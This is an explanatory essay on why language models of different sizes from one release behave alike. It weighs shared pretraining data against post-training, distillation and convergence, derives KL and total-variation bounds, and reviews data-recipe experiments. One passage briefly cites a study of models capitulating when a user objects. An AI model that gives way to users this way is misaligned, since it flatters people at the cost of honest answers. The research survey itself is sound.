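# Why models trained on similar data may share behaviour across sizes and versions

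## The hypothesis and its rival explanations

Developers usually release large language models in several sizes, and people who test them often find that models from the same release lean the same way on moral questions, favour the same phrasings and make the same sorts of mistake. One explanation is that they all learned from the same text.

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, used a model to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right such as privacy or freedom of movement, and put them to other models in eight languages. A judge model graded each written reply from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The researchers also compared models of different sizes, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They tested Alibaba's Qwen 3 at 8, 14, 32 and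 235 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion, and three models from the French company Mistral AI, which they call Mistral 2, at 12, 24 and 123 billion. They found no systematic relation between size and endorsement, but scores did differ between developers. On a parallel set of scenarios built from the European Convention on Human Rights, the largest Gemma 3 averaged 2.37, the largest Qwen 3 averaged 3.27 and the largest Mistral averaged 3.47.

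Samway and colleagues take the missing size effect as a sign of "deeper properties of training data or alignment procedures". Their comparison doesn't separate these two causes, and elsewhere in the paper they leave the question open. Finding "no systematic relation" between size and behaviour is also weaker than finding that the models behave alike, because with three or four sizes per group, scores could vary a lot from one size to the next without forming a trend.

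Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, report something similar for mistakes. They gave some 15,000 mathematics problems to Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters, had another model sort the wrong answers into kinds of error (such as a skipped logical step or a misread problem), and ranked the kinds by frequency. The pooled ranking of the three smaller models correlated with that of the largest at 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. For Meta's Llama models the figure was 0.88. Between Qwen and Llama it fell to 0.46 in one direction and 0.43 in the other. Within Qwen, the match with the 72-billion model rose with size, from 0.79 for the smallest model to 0.84 for the 7-billion one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the similarity may come from architecture, tokenizers, pretraining and instruction tuning, which models of different sizes in a family typically share, but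 they did not test any of these causes.

### The hypothesis and its terms

The hypothesis is that *models of one version behave alike at every size because they share pretraining data*. Measuring their behaviour can show whether they are alike, but not whether shared data is the cause. If it is, and a developer trained the same sizes again on different text with everything else unchanged, the sizes would still behave alike, but in a different way. The original pattern would survive if the developer kept the text and changed the rest.

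Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. A token is a word or part of a word, and the tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers, preference training (which favours the answers that people or other models prefer) and reinforcement learning (which rewards results such as a correct solution). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining and post-training for eight models with between 0.6 and 235 billion parameters. Pretraining used about 36 trillion tokens, starting with general text, then moving to a mixture with more science, code and reasoning, and finally to long documents. Post-training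 followed in several stages.

Size here means the number of parameters. A version is one release generation, such as all eight Qwen3 models, and a family is everything a developer releases under one name, so Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are two versions of one family. A data recipe is a pretraining corpus plus the choices made in filtering it, removing duplicates and mixing its sources. Sizes of one version usually share a recipe but may be trained on different amounts of data, so "the same data" often means "similar data". According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 27-billion-parameter model was trained on 14 trillion tokens, the 12-billion one on 12 trillion, the 4-billion one on 4 trillion and the smallest on 2 trillion.

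A run is one complete pass of training, which produces a final set of weights (the values of the model's parameters). The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. Models from two runs that differ only in their seed can behave differently, and the size of that difference shows how much variation to expect from chance alone.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict the token that came next in the text. In the form of distillation that *Gemma 2* (2024) describes, the student instead learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. It minimises −Σ P_T(x | c) log P_S(x | c), where c is the preceding text, x runs over the possible next tokens, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities.

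A behavioural signature, finally, is a measurable pattern in a model's outputs that sets it, or its relatives, apart from other models.

### Three distinctions

If a test of only Qwen models finds the same bias at every size, the bias may be a trait of Qwen or of language models in general. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 models across a 64-fold range of sizes lean towards the more popular option in multiple-choice questions, but so do the models in every other family in the study. Many patterns are partly general and partly specific to a family. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) estimated which way each model leans on many pairs of opinions. Most models leaned in the same direction, and agreement was closer within a family, as between Gemma 3 at 12 and 27 billion parameters. The errors that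 Wu and colleagues collected also fit this pattern. Adding critiques of small Llama models' mistakes to the prompt raised the large Qwen model's score on one mathematics benchmark from 80.5 to 82.3, while critiques of small Qwen models' mistakes raised it to 84.0.

A pattern common to all models may still come from data, because developers draw on much of the same public text. But it cannot show that one developer's training recipe had a distinct effect. To show that, models within a version must resemble each other more than unrelated models do.

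The next distinction is between a rate and a profile. A rate is how often a model shows a behaviour, averaged over many prompts, while a profile records which prompts bring it out. Suppose two models each refuse 20 prompts out of 100. Their rates are identical, but they may refuse the same 20 prompts or have none in common. If their refusals were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about four. A matching profile is much less likely to arise by chance than a matching rate, but it still needs a comparison with unrelated models, since some prompts lead nearly every model to refuse. Samway and colleagues compare sizes by average scores, which are rates. Wu and colleagues use the word "profile" for what is here called a set of rates. Their profile records how common each kind of error is, but not whether the small and the large model fail on the same problems.

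Similarity across sizes also differs from similarity across versions. Models of different sizes within one version normally share a recipe, a tokenizer and a post-training procedure, but a developer may change all of these between versions. Qwen3 was pretrained on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5 and covered 119 languages, up from 29. However, Qwen2.5 models transcribed documents and wrote synthetic text for Qwen3's corpus, so the two versions were still connected. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) offers one way to separate size from version. It took a large current model, a smaller current model and a large older-generation model from each of four families.

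Published comparisons often mix differences in size with differences in version. The human-rights study, for example, groups a 12-billion-parameter model and a 24-billion-parameter model as "Mistral 2". Mistral AI's *Mistral NeMo* (2024) describes the 12-billion model as a joint project with the chip maker NVIDIA that introduced a new tokenizer. The 24-billion size matches a model that Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (2025) announced six months later, which was trained without synthetic data or reinforcement learning. These look like separate releases, so their similarity, whatever its cause, is poor evidence about sizes of one version.

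*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) measured how models represent emotions internally. Among fifteen pairs of models, Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 at 3 billion were the most alike, with a correlation of 0.919, although they were trained at different times on different mixtures of data. This seems to support a family trait that persists when the training changes, but part of the similarity may be inherited if the two models share a parent model. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models give way when a user objects, notes that its own Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters share a parent and are not independent runs.

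### The rival causes

Models of different sizes within one version share a tokenizer and most of their architecture, the layout of the network. The tokenizer decides which strings a model handles as units, so it might affect wording or arithmetic at every size, but it is harder to see how it would produce a view on freedom of movement. Architecture also looks weak as a general explanation, at least for word prediction. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) followed three quite different architectures through training and found that their predictions changed in much the same way.

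Shared post-training is a more serious rival, especially for values and manners, which post-training is meant to shape. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes quirks that models pick up from accidental regularities in post-training data. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. For Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 with published training data, the paper traces such failures to particular patterns in the fine-tuning examples and tests the link by altering the data. If a developer fine-tuned several sizes of one version on the same flawed examples, each would probably show similar quirks. Comparing sizes alone could not then separate this explanation from the pretraining hypothesis, but tracing the quirks to the fine-tuning data would point to post-training.

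Some signatures appear only after post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used prompts in which a fair coin decides whether the model must do a harmless or a harmful task, and measured whether the model expected the coin to favour the harmless one. Base models of every size stayed close to even odds, with one mild exception. Post-trained models tilted towards the harmless task, except for a small Gemma 3 model that leaned slightly the other way, and the tilt grew with size within each family. The behaviour appears with post-training and varies with size, and both facts fit the hypothesis poorly. Pretraining could still have supplied what post-training brought out, and Qwen, the family with the largest tilt, is also the one whose largest base model already showed a mild tilt.

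Distillation is another possible explanation, since small models that learn from the same large model may copy its behaviour. Every Gemma 3 model learned from a teacher during pretraining, and the smaller Qwen3 models, including those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned from larger Qwen3 models during post-training. Distillation could therefore explain shared behaviour within two of the three groups in the human-rights comparison.

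The remaining rival explanation is that models converge, so that any sufficiently capable model may end up behaving in much the same way, whatever its training data. Michaelov and colleagues provide some support for this. Across models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two training corpora, three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models assign to words: how frequent a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. But the unexplained variation could easily include opinions and quirks. Convergence also doesn't easily explain why model families remain distinguishable. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) found that convergence is partial and structured by family and generation, and Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large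 Language Models*, found that families still form clusters even as the distances between them shrink.

### What each cause predicts

An experimenter can tell the causes apart by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. For each cause on the left, the table shows what should happen to a signature shared across the sizes of one version if that cause were the only one.

| Cause of the likeness | Change the size | Change the seed | Change the pretraining data | Change the post-training | Change the teacher |
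|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pretraining data | Stays | Stays | Changes | Stays, perhaps fainter | Stays |
| Shared tokenizer and architecture | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Shared post-training | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes; base models lack it | Stays, unless the teacher wrote the post-training examples |
| Distillation from one teacher | Stays among its students | Stays | Stays | Stays if distillation took place in pretraining | Changes |
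| Convergence of capable models | Grows clearer in larger models | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The size column is nearly uniform because every explanation predicts similar behaviour across sizes. The studies of human rights and of mathematical errors varied size and found this similarity, so their results can't separate the explanations. The seed column is also uniform, but changing the seed tests whether there is a stable signature to explain. If a new seed changes the behaviour as much as new data does, there is none. Only the last three columns separate the causes, and even there an experimenter has to take care, because a new teacher also brings what it learned from its own pretraining data. Distinguishing the effect of the tokenizer and architecture from general convergence also requires changing the tokenizer or the architecture.

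"Stays" in the size column is a prediction and may be wrong. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on the same mixture of mathematical text, then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to both. The small model came to write its answers as code, and the larger one came to write them in ordinary language. Both styles were in the data, but model size determined which one became dominant. This is compatible with *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), which found that changing the training data generally shifts the predictions of small and large models in similar ways, because two models can respond similarly to new data and still tend to produce different kinds of answers.

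Comparisons of existing models can roughly fill in parts of the table. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how models spread attention, the weight they give to each token of a text, and grouped pairs of models by what they share. A base model and its post-trained form agreed at 0.97 on average, and two sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, at 0.89. Models with the same architecture from different developers agreed at 0.79, and models that shared neither developer, data nor tokenizer at 0.76. Pairs that differed only in their seed agreed at 0.82, but on longer texts, so that figure is not directly comparable with the others. On this measure, post-training changes little and a common architecture adds little, roughly as the data hypothesis would predict. However, attention is internal to the model, and the harmlessness tilt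 shows that post-training can change what a model does much more than this measure suggests.

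## Why the same data should lead to similar behaviour: the theory

Each body of text has a single best set of next-token predictions, so pretraining pushes models of every size towards the same target. A short calculation gives a limit on how far apart two models can then end up, but the limit is looser than one might hope.

### One target for every size

Let p(x | c) be the probability that token x follows the preceding text c in the kind of text that the corpus samples, and let q(x | c) be the probability that a model gives it. The cross-entropy loss L(q) is the average of −log q(x | c) over contexts and the tokens that follow them. Adding and subtracting log p(x | c) splits it in two:

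L(q) = E[−log p(x | c)] + E[log (p(x | c) / q(x | c))] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor. No model can lower it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q matches p in the contexts that occur in the text. The loss is therefore lowest when q = p, and *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) builds on this property to explain what language models learn. The KL term is the model's excess loss, e, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each) when the logarithms are natural.

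We cannot calculate the excess from a loss figure alone. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) identifies the entropy with the constant term in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to model size and amount of data. But splitting a given loss into entropy and excess would require human judgements of how predictable the text is. We can more easily calculate the difference between two models' excesses. If both models use the same tokenizer and predict the same text, the entropy cancels, and e1 − e2 is the difference between their losses.

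### From loss to distance

Loss is an average over a whole corpus, whereas a behavioural signature shows up in particular contexts. Total variation distance connects the two. For two distributions, TV(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event, so it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits it in terms of the KL divergence:

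TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

This holds in each context separately. An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so over all contexts the mean distance between a model and its target is at most √(e/2). Now take two models, q1 and q2. The distance between them cannot exceed the distance from the first to p plus the distance from p to the second (the triangle inequality), which gives

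E[TV(q1, q2)] ≤ √(e1/2) + √(e2/2)

Suppose a small model has an excess loss of 0.18 nats per token and a large one has 0.02. The first term is √0.09 = 0.3 and the second is √0.01 = 0.1, so the average distance between the models is at most 0.4. That would still allow one model to give some word a probability of 0.7 where the other gives it 0.3, in every context. A value near zero would mean that the models have similar profiles and not merely similar rates, because the comparison runs context by context.

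The bound also shrinks slowly as excess loss falls. Halving it requires cutting excess loss by a factor of four, and reaching 0.1 would require both models to have an excess of only 0.005 nats. A gap in loss between the models also limits how low the bound can go. Here the gap is 0.16 nats, so the small model's excess is at least 0.16 nats even if the large model is perfect, and the bound cannot fall below √0.08, or about 0.28.

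The bound becomes weaker as replies get longer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) defines the excess per token as the KL divergence over a whole passage divided by the passage's length. Over T tokens the excess adds up to T times e, so the bound grows with √T. In the example, the bound is 0.4 × √T, which passes 1 at the seventh token. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing for a reply of even one sentence.

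The two models may still be close together. The triangle inequality allows for the worst case, in which they miss the target in opposite directions, but models that miss it in the same direction can be much closer.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence between real models from the probabilities they assign to 10,000 passages. The models included Pythia, a suite of many sizes trained on one public corpus. Pythia models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed were about 0.1 bits per byte of text apart. Models of different sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, were between 0.15 and 1.7 bits per byte apart. If a token averages four bytes, 0.15 bits per byte is about 0.4 nats per token, and Pinsker's inequality, applied directly to the pair,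 limits their average total variation distance to about 0.46. At 1.7 bits per byte, the bound is above 1, the largest possible distance, so it rules nothing out.

The median distance between two randomly chosen models of any type was 2.2. The closest Pythia sizes were hardly further apart than two seeds, but the most distant pair came fairly close to that median despite the shared data.

### Different corpora and different prompts

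Developers rarely train on the same corpus, so suppose the two models have targets p1 and p2 that differ by d on average. The bound must then include the difference between the targets, and it becomes d + √(e1/2) + √(e2/2). If d is 0.2, the bound in the worked example rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

*The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models* (2021) derives a related bound on loss. Given enough data and capacity, a model trained on one corpus has a loss on a second corpus no greater than the sum of the second corpus's entropy, the KL divergence between the two, and a small error. A slight change to the training data should therefore make a model's predictions only slightly worse.

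The hypothesis also requires that different data lead to different behaviour, since shared data explains a version's signature only if other data would have produced a different one. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the models is at least d − √(e1/2) − √(e2/2). In the example this bound is 0.2 − 0.4, which is negative and so guarantees no difference. The two corpora would have to differ by more than 0.4 on average for the theory to guarantee that models that fit their data this well behave differently.

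There is a further complication. Excess loss is an average over the training text, while the prompts that people use to test a model come from elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues, who mapped the outputs of 32 models, prove a theorem that takes this into account. It gives a sufficient condition for two models to behave alike: the training data cover the prompts, both models have a small excess loss, and their target distributions are similar. In symbols,

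average distance ≤ η + √(κ1ε1/2) + √(κ2ε2/2)

Here η is the average distance between the two targets on the test prompts, and each ε is a model's excess loss over a whole reply, not per token. The new quantity is κ, the largest factor by which any prompt is more common in the test than in training. If some test prompts never occur in training, κ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Smaller mismatches also weaken the guarantee. For two models with the same target and excess losses of 0.18 and 0.02, the bound is 0.4 when κ is 1 for both, 0.8 when κ is 4, and above 1 once κ passes 6.25.

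The two models' average scores can't differ by more than the bound on any score between 0 and 1 that a tester might give a reply, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. A small bound therefore means the models behave similarly on every such measure. It doesn't mean their replies are good, as Qiao and colleagues note, because the models may both be wrong in the same way. They also prove a version that compares meaning by measuring the distance between numerical representations of the replies, so differently worded replies with the same content count as close. The theorem covers only outputs, whereas under the Platonic representation hypothesis models' internal representations also converge.

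Size and architecture enter the formula only through the excess loss, so a small and a large model would have to behave alike if both predicted well enough. The guarantee assumes that models pick their words at random according to their probabilities, but many tests take the most probable word each time. If one model gives "yes" 0.51 and "no" 0.49, and another gives the reverse, the distance between them is only 0.02, but they answer differently every time in such a test.

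Qiao and colleagues present the theorem as "a possible training-side account" of why models resemble each other, not as an explanation of their own results. They could not observe η, κ or ε for any of the 32 models. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so models that fail it may still be alike for other reasons.

### Agreement without accuracy

The arguments so far all rely on both models being close to the target p, which makes them alike. Two models might also be close to each other while both are some way from p.

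Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove a result of this kind for models that predict numbers. If two models disagree, averaging their predictions lowers the error, and the more they disagree, the more it does so. A network of twice the size can hold both models side by side and output their average. So if doubling the size would hardly reduce the error, the two models cannot disagree much. With D for the mean squared difference between their predictions, R(n) for the lowest error that any network of size n can reach, and ε for the most by which either model falls short of that,

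D ≤ 4 × (R(n) − R(2n) + ε)

Suppose the lowest squared error is 0.110 at one size and 0.105 at twice that size, and both models reach the lowest error for their size. Then D is at most 0.02. An argument through perfect predictions, like the one from Pinsker's inequality, would only show that D is at most 0.44. The first bound depends on how little the error falls when the size doubles, so it can be small even when the models aren't very accurate.

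How soon the curve flattens depends on the task. Under the usual scaling laws, the gain from doubling a model's size shrinks as n^(−γ), and Eaton and colleagues put γ between about 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. Halving the bound takes a fourfold increase in size when γ is 0.5 and a millionfold increase when it is 0.05.

They suggest that their result may help explain why separately trained language models agree as much as they do, but it doesn't apply directly to those models. The proof covers squared error and other strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The pretraining loss doesn't meet this requirement because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. The theorem for networks also compares two models of the same size. The reasoning extends to different sizes by comparing both models with a network large enough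 to contain the pair, but the bound then includes the small model's entire shortfall against that network, so it again depends on the gap in loss.

One argument for similar behaviour across model sizes is based on width, the number of units in each layer of a network. Very wide networks stop learning new internal features under some ways of setting the starting weights and learning rates. Maximal update parameterization (μP) adjusts both as width grows, so that networks keep learning features and approach a definite limit. Two networks near that limit compute almost the same function, including its errors.

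Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks of practical widths get near the limit. They trained image and language models under μP, mostly without repeating data, and compared losses, outputs on single test items and, for transformers, attention patterns. On an easy image task, networks only 128 wide behaved like much wider ones throughout training. ImageNet photographs required widths of about 512, and Wikipedia text about 4,000, which is within the range of real language models. On the harder tasks, the agreement held early in training and then gradually broke down, sooner for narrower networks.

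Vyas and colleagues traced the breakdown to two effects. The first is random variation from the starting weights, which shrinks with width and disappears when the outputs of many networks are averaged. The second is the gap that remains after averaging, which the paper calls the bias of narrower width. An average over many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. In a simplified setting, they found that narrow networks fall behind because they must learn more of the task through components they pick up slowly. This suggests that small models follow the same path as large ones but lag behind, at least where the simplified setting is representative.

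The 2023 experiments held training time fixed across widths, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) increased training time with model size so that each model made the best use of computing power. They subtracted the estimated lowest achievable loss from each model's loss curve, then divided the result by its final value. The models were small transformers, with about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained to predict chess moves or encoded images. The rescaled curves for all sizes fell on a single curve. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves for different sizes differed less, for much of training, than the unscaled curves from runs of a single size with different random seeds.

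A common form of scaling law explains the basic effect. It gives the loss as L0 + t^(−μ) + N^(−ν), where t is the number of training tokens, N is the model's size, and L0 is the lowest achievable loss. The best use of computing power keeps the last two terms in a fixed ratio, r = ν/μ. After rescaling, a model that is a fraction s of the way through training has a loss of (r·s^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1). This doesn't depend on N, so models of every size follow the same curve.

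Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same in Celerity, a family of working language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters that vary in depth as well as width. The curves coincided when all sizes had the same training tokens per parameter, learning-rate schedule and optimizer timescale (roughly, the share of training over which the optimizer averages its updates). The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models did not coincide, because tokens per parameter and timescale varied between sizes. Such variation is common. For example, Gemma 3 had about 520 training tokens per parameter at 27 billion parameters and about 1,000 at 4 billion, by the figures in Google's report.

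The later work extended the finding of consistency across sizes to full-length training, but it used a coarser measure. Vyas and colleagues compared predictions on individual items, while the later work compared rescaled loss curves. A loss curve has one number per step, and the rescaling removes the difference in final loss. Two sizes whose curves coincide improve at the same relative pace but may still disagree about any particular token.

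### Where the theory stops

KL divergence weights each context by how often it occurs in the text, so contexts that never occur don't affect it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show the effect in a tiny artificial language. Each string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's, so it follows two rules: the letters balance, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so the training data don't determine how it should continue. The researchers tested whether a transformer would still balance the letters after such prompts. With ordinary training, it did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds. They then trained one model with an extra loss term that encouraged balancing and another with a term that discouraged it. All three models reached the same test loss but differed widely in how often they balanced the letters.

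Few prompts have zero probability in real text, but very rare prompts cause almost the same problem. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a standard theoretical model of this ability, a language model can be arbitrarily close to the target in KL divergence and still lack the ability, provided the prompt is long enough. Long strings of worked examples are so improbable in the training text that getting them wrong barely increases the divergence, which corresponds to a very large κ in the terms of Qiao and colleagues.

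When the training data don't determine how a model should respond to a prompt, its behaviour depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture and training method. If these biases are the same at every size, small and large models may agree for reasons that have little to do with the data. If they vary with size or random seed, models trained on the same data may disagree, a problem researchers call underspecification.

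Post-training changes the target. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, so the same algebra applies, with the distribution of example answers replacing p. When Gemma models were distilled, the teacher's probabilities replaced p. Training on any shared target makes models more similar, so the theory supports two of the rival explanations as much as it supports the hypothesis.

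Preference training and reinforcement learning fit this theory less easily, because they reward good replies and do not simply imitate a body of text. Qiao and colleagues say that applying their theorem to a post-trained model would require a separate argument that the model has a small excess loss relative to some suitable target. Post-training can also change a model a lot. Kishino and colleagues found a median distance of 0.40 bits per byte between a base model and its fine-tuned form, four times the distance between Pythia models trained with different seeds.

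The theory is weakest for small models, whose excess loss includes errors that more data would not fix. Qiao and colleagues divide excess loss into the parts caused by the model's limited capacity, imperfect optimisation, and too little training text. Only the last part shrinks as the data grow. A small model that gets long multiplication wrong because it lacks capacity is not necessarily reproducing anything in its corpus. Other small models may well make the same mistake, whatever their data, while larger models in the same family do not.

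A misconception that is common in the corpus is part of p, the distribution of the training text. As the excess loss falls, a model's probability of repeating it must therefore approach its frequency in the text, at least in contexts that the text covers well. In base models, behaviours that come from the data should persist or become clearer with size, while errors caused by limited ability should become less common. The mathematical errors that Wu and colleagues sorted could include both kinds, and a ranking of error types cannot show which ones came from the data.

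## Experiments that train several sizes on the same data

The theory guarantees little for models of realistic size, so we need experiments to find out whether small and large models learn the same things from the same text. The cleanest design is to pretrain models of every size on each of several corpora, without post-training or a teacher model, and check whether changing the corpus affects small and large models in the same way. This is expensive, and the largest models in the main experiments have about a billion parameters. Nearly all of these experiments measure loss or benchmark scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about values and manners.

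### How a change of data affects small and large models

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry pretrained models of about 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets. Six were natural sources: a general mixture, arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia, scientific articles and Markdown files. The other four were selections from C4, a corpus of web pages. The researchers made three of these with algorithms that picked pages expected to improve performance on particular tasks, and the fourth by reversing one of the algorithms to pick the pages expected to do the most harm. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which came to roughly 15 billion tokens for the largest and less than 1 billion for the smallest.

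The researchers then measured every model's loss on six test sets: two general corpora, C4 and the Pile, plus SQuAD (questions about a passage), TriviaQA (general knowledge), LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a story) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). For each test set, they plotted the small model's loss against the large model's, with one point per training set. If data affects both sizes alike, the ten points should fall on a line. They mostly did, even when the small models had 57 million parameters and were trained with 175 times less computing power than the 760-million-parameter models. For the smallest models, which used 370 times less computing power, the points fit a line less closely, but only on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

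On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some small models were no more accurate than random guessing, yet their losses still rose and fell with those of the large models. This can happen because loss depends on the probability of the right answer, even when the model ranks another answer higher. If a change of data raises this probability from 0.20 to 0.24, the loss falls by 0.18 nats, but the model may still choose a wrong option. Data can therefore affect a small model's probabilities without changing its accuracy.

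Averages can also hide disagreement, so Khaddaj and colleagues repeated the comparison for individual test items, which comes closer to comparing profiles. On the great majority of HellaSwag items, the small and large models' losses rose and fell together across the training sets. On SQuAD, this relationship was weaker and varied a lot between items.

They also tested whether small and large networks depend on the same training examples, this time using image classifiers. They estimated how much each training image helped or hurt the prediction for a given test image, then checked how well these estimates predicted the largest network's results after they retrained it on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet photographs, the correlation was about 0.21 with estimates from the largest network itself and 0.19 with estimates from networks 1,000 times smaller, so the small networks' estimates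 were nearly as good. Both correlations are low, partly because the estimation method is weak and partly because training is random.

These correlations measure how similarly models respond to different training data, not how similar the models are. Suppose three training sets give a small model losses of 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8, and a large model losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4. The correlation is perfect, although the models never have the same loss. The hypothesis does, however, predict a shared response.

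A bigger weakness is that the ten training sets are so different. A model trained only on Markdown files will be bad at predicting the end of a story, whatever its size. Competing developers' corpora are much more alike than Markdown and Wikipedia are, so the agreement between sizes could be weaker for models trained on them.

### Ranking realistic data recipes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested differences in training data closer to those between real developers. They compared 25 data recipes, including several popular web corpora, versions of one corpus without its code or its Reddit posts, versions with stricter quality filters, and mixtures of two corpora in different proportions. On each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. They trained every model on 100 tokens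 per parameter.

The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the recipe that scored better at a small size also scored better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Rankings at 150 million parameters matched those at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.6, since τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree.

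Some of the remaining 20% is probably noise. For some recipes, the standard deviation between runs of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks, so two recipes of similar quality could easily swap places by chance. But some swaps may be real, because one recipe can suit small models and another large ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that the recipes' performance curves often crossed as model size grew, though they could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

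How well small models' results rank the recipes also varies widely by task, which the 80% figure doesn't show. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, results from models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power were enough to rank the recipes. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the rankings were better than chance only when they came from intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the 1-billion models themselves. Part of the difference comes from how researchers score the answers. On two programming benchmarks, small models' accuracy was useless for ranking recipes, but the probability they gave to correct solutions ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. Khaddaj and colleagues found something similar for models at chance accuracy.

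The ranking also depends on how the small models are trained. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 recipes by loss on the Pile, first with a 125-million-parameter model and then with a 1-billion-parameter model. They tuned the larger model's training settings separately for each recipe, as developers do in practice. When the small model used a standard learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly. With a very small learning rate, their correlation rose above 0.95. In one case, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the order of a web corpus and a more strictly deduplicated version of it, even though the model size stayed the same.

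Wang and colleagues explain this with a single step of training. If g is the gradient of the loss on the training text, v the gradient of the loss on the test text, H the curvature of the test loss and η the learning rate, then one step changes the test loss by about

−η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures how far learning the training text also helps with the test text. It dominates when η is tiny, so the ranking then mostly reflects how similar each recipe is to the test text. The second term grows with the square of η and can reverse the ranking at ordinary learning rates. Results from different model sizes therefore agree best on the part of a recipe's effect that comes from its similarity to the test text. Their agreement at ordinary learning rates is less certain because it depends on the training settings as well as the text.

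A controlled experiment with small models can show that data caused a difference in those models, but it cannot establish that the result holds for much larger ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes the general point that researchers must check results from small models at the larger scale. Many released models are ten to several hundred times larger than the biggest in these experiments.

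### What fixes the relation between training loss and test loss

Rankings show which recipe wins but not what a recipe does to a model. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared the same model's losses on different texts. As a model trains, its loss on general text falls, and so does its loss on test questions. Plotting one against the other gives a curve. The researchers found that it generally follows a shifted power law:

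L_test ≈ K × (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

L_val is the loss on held-out general text, and L_test is the loss on the correct answers to test questions. E_val and E_test are the lowest values of these losses that a model trained on the given corpus could reach. K and κ are fitted numbers that set the slope and bend of the curve. Suppose E_val is 2.5, E_test is 3.0, K is 1.5 and κ is 1. A model with a validation loss of 3.1 then has a test loss of 3.9, and a model on the same curve with a validation loss of 2.9 has a test loss of 3.6. If another corpus raised E_test to 3.6, the same two validation losses would correspond to test losses of 4.5 and 4.2.

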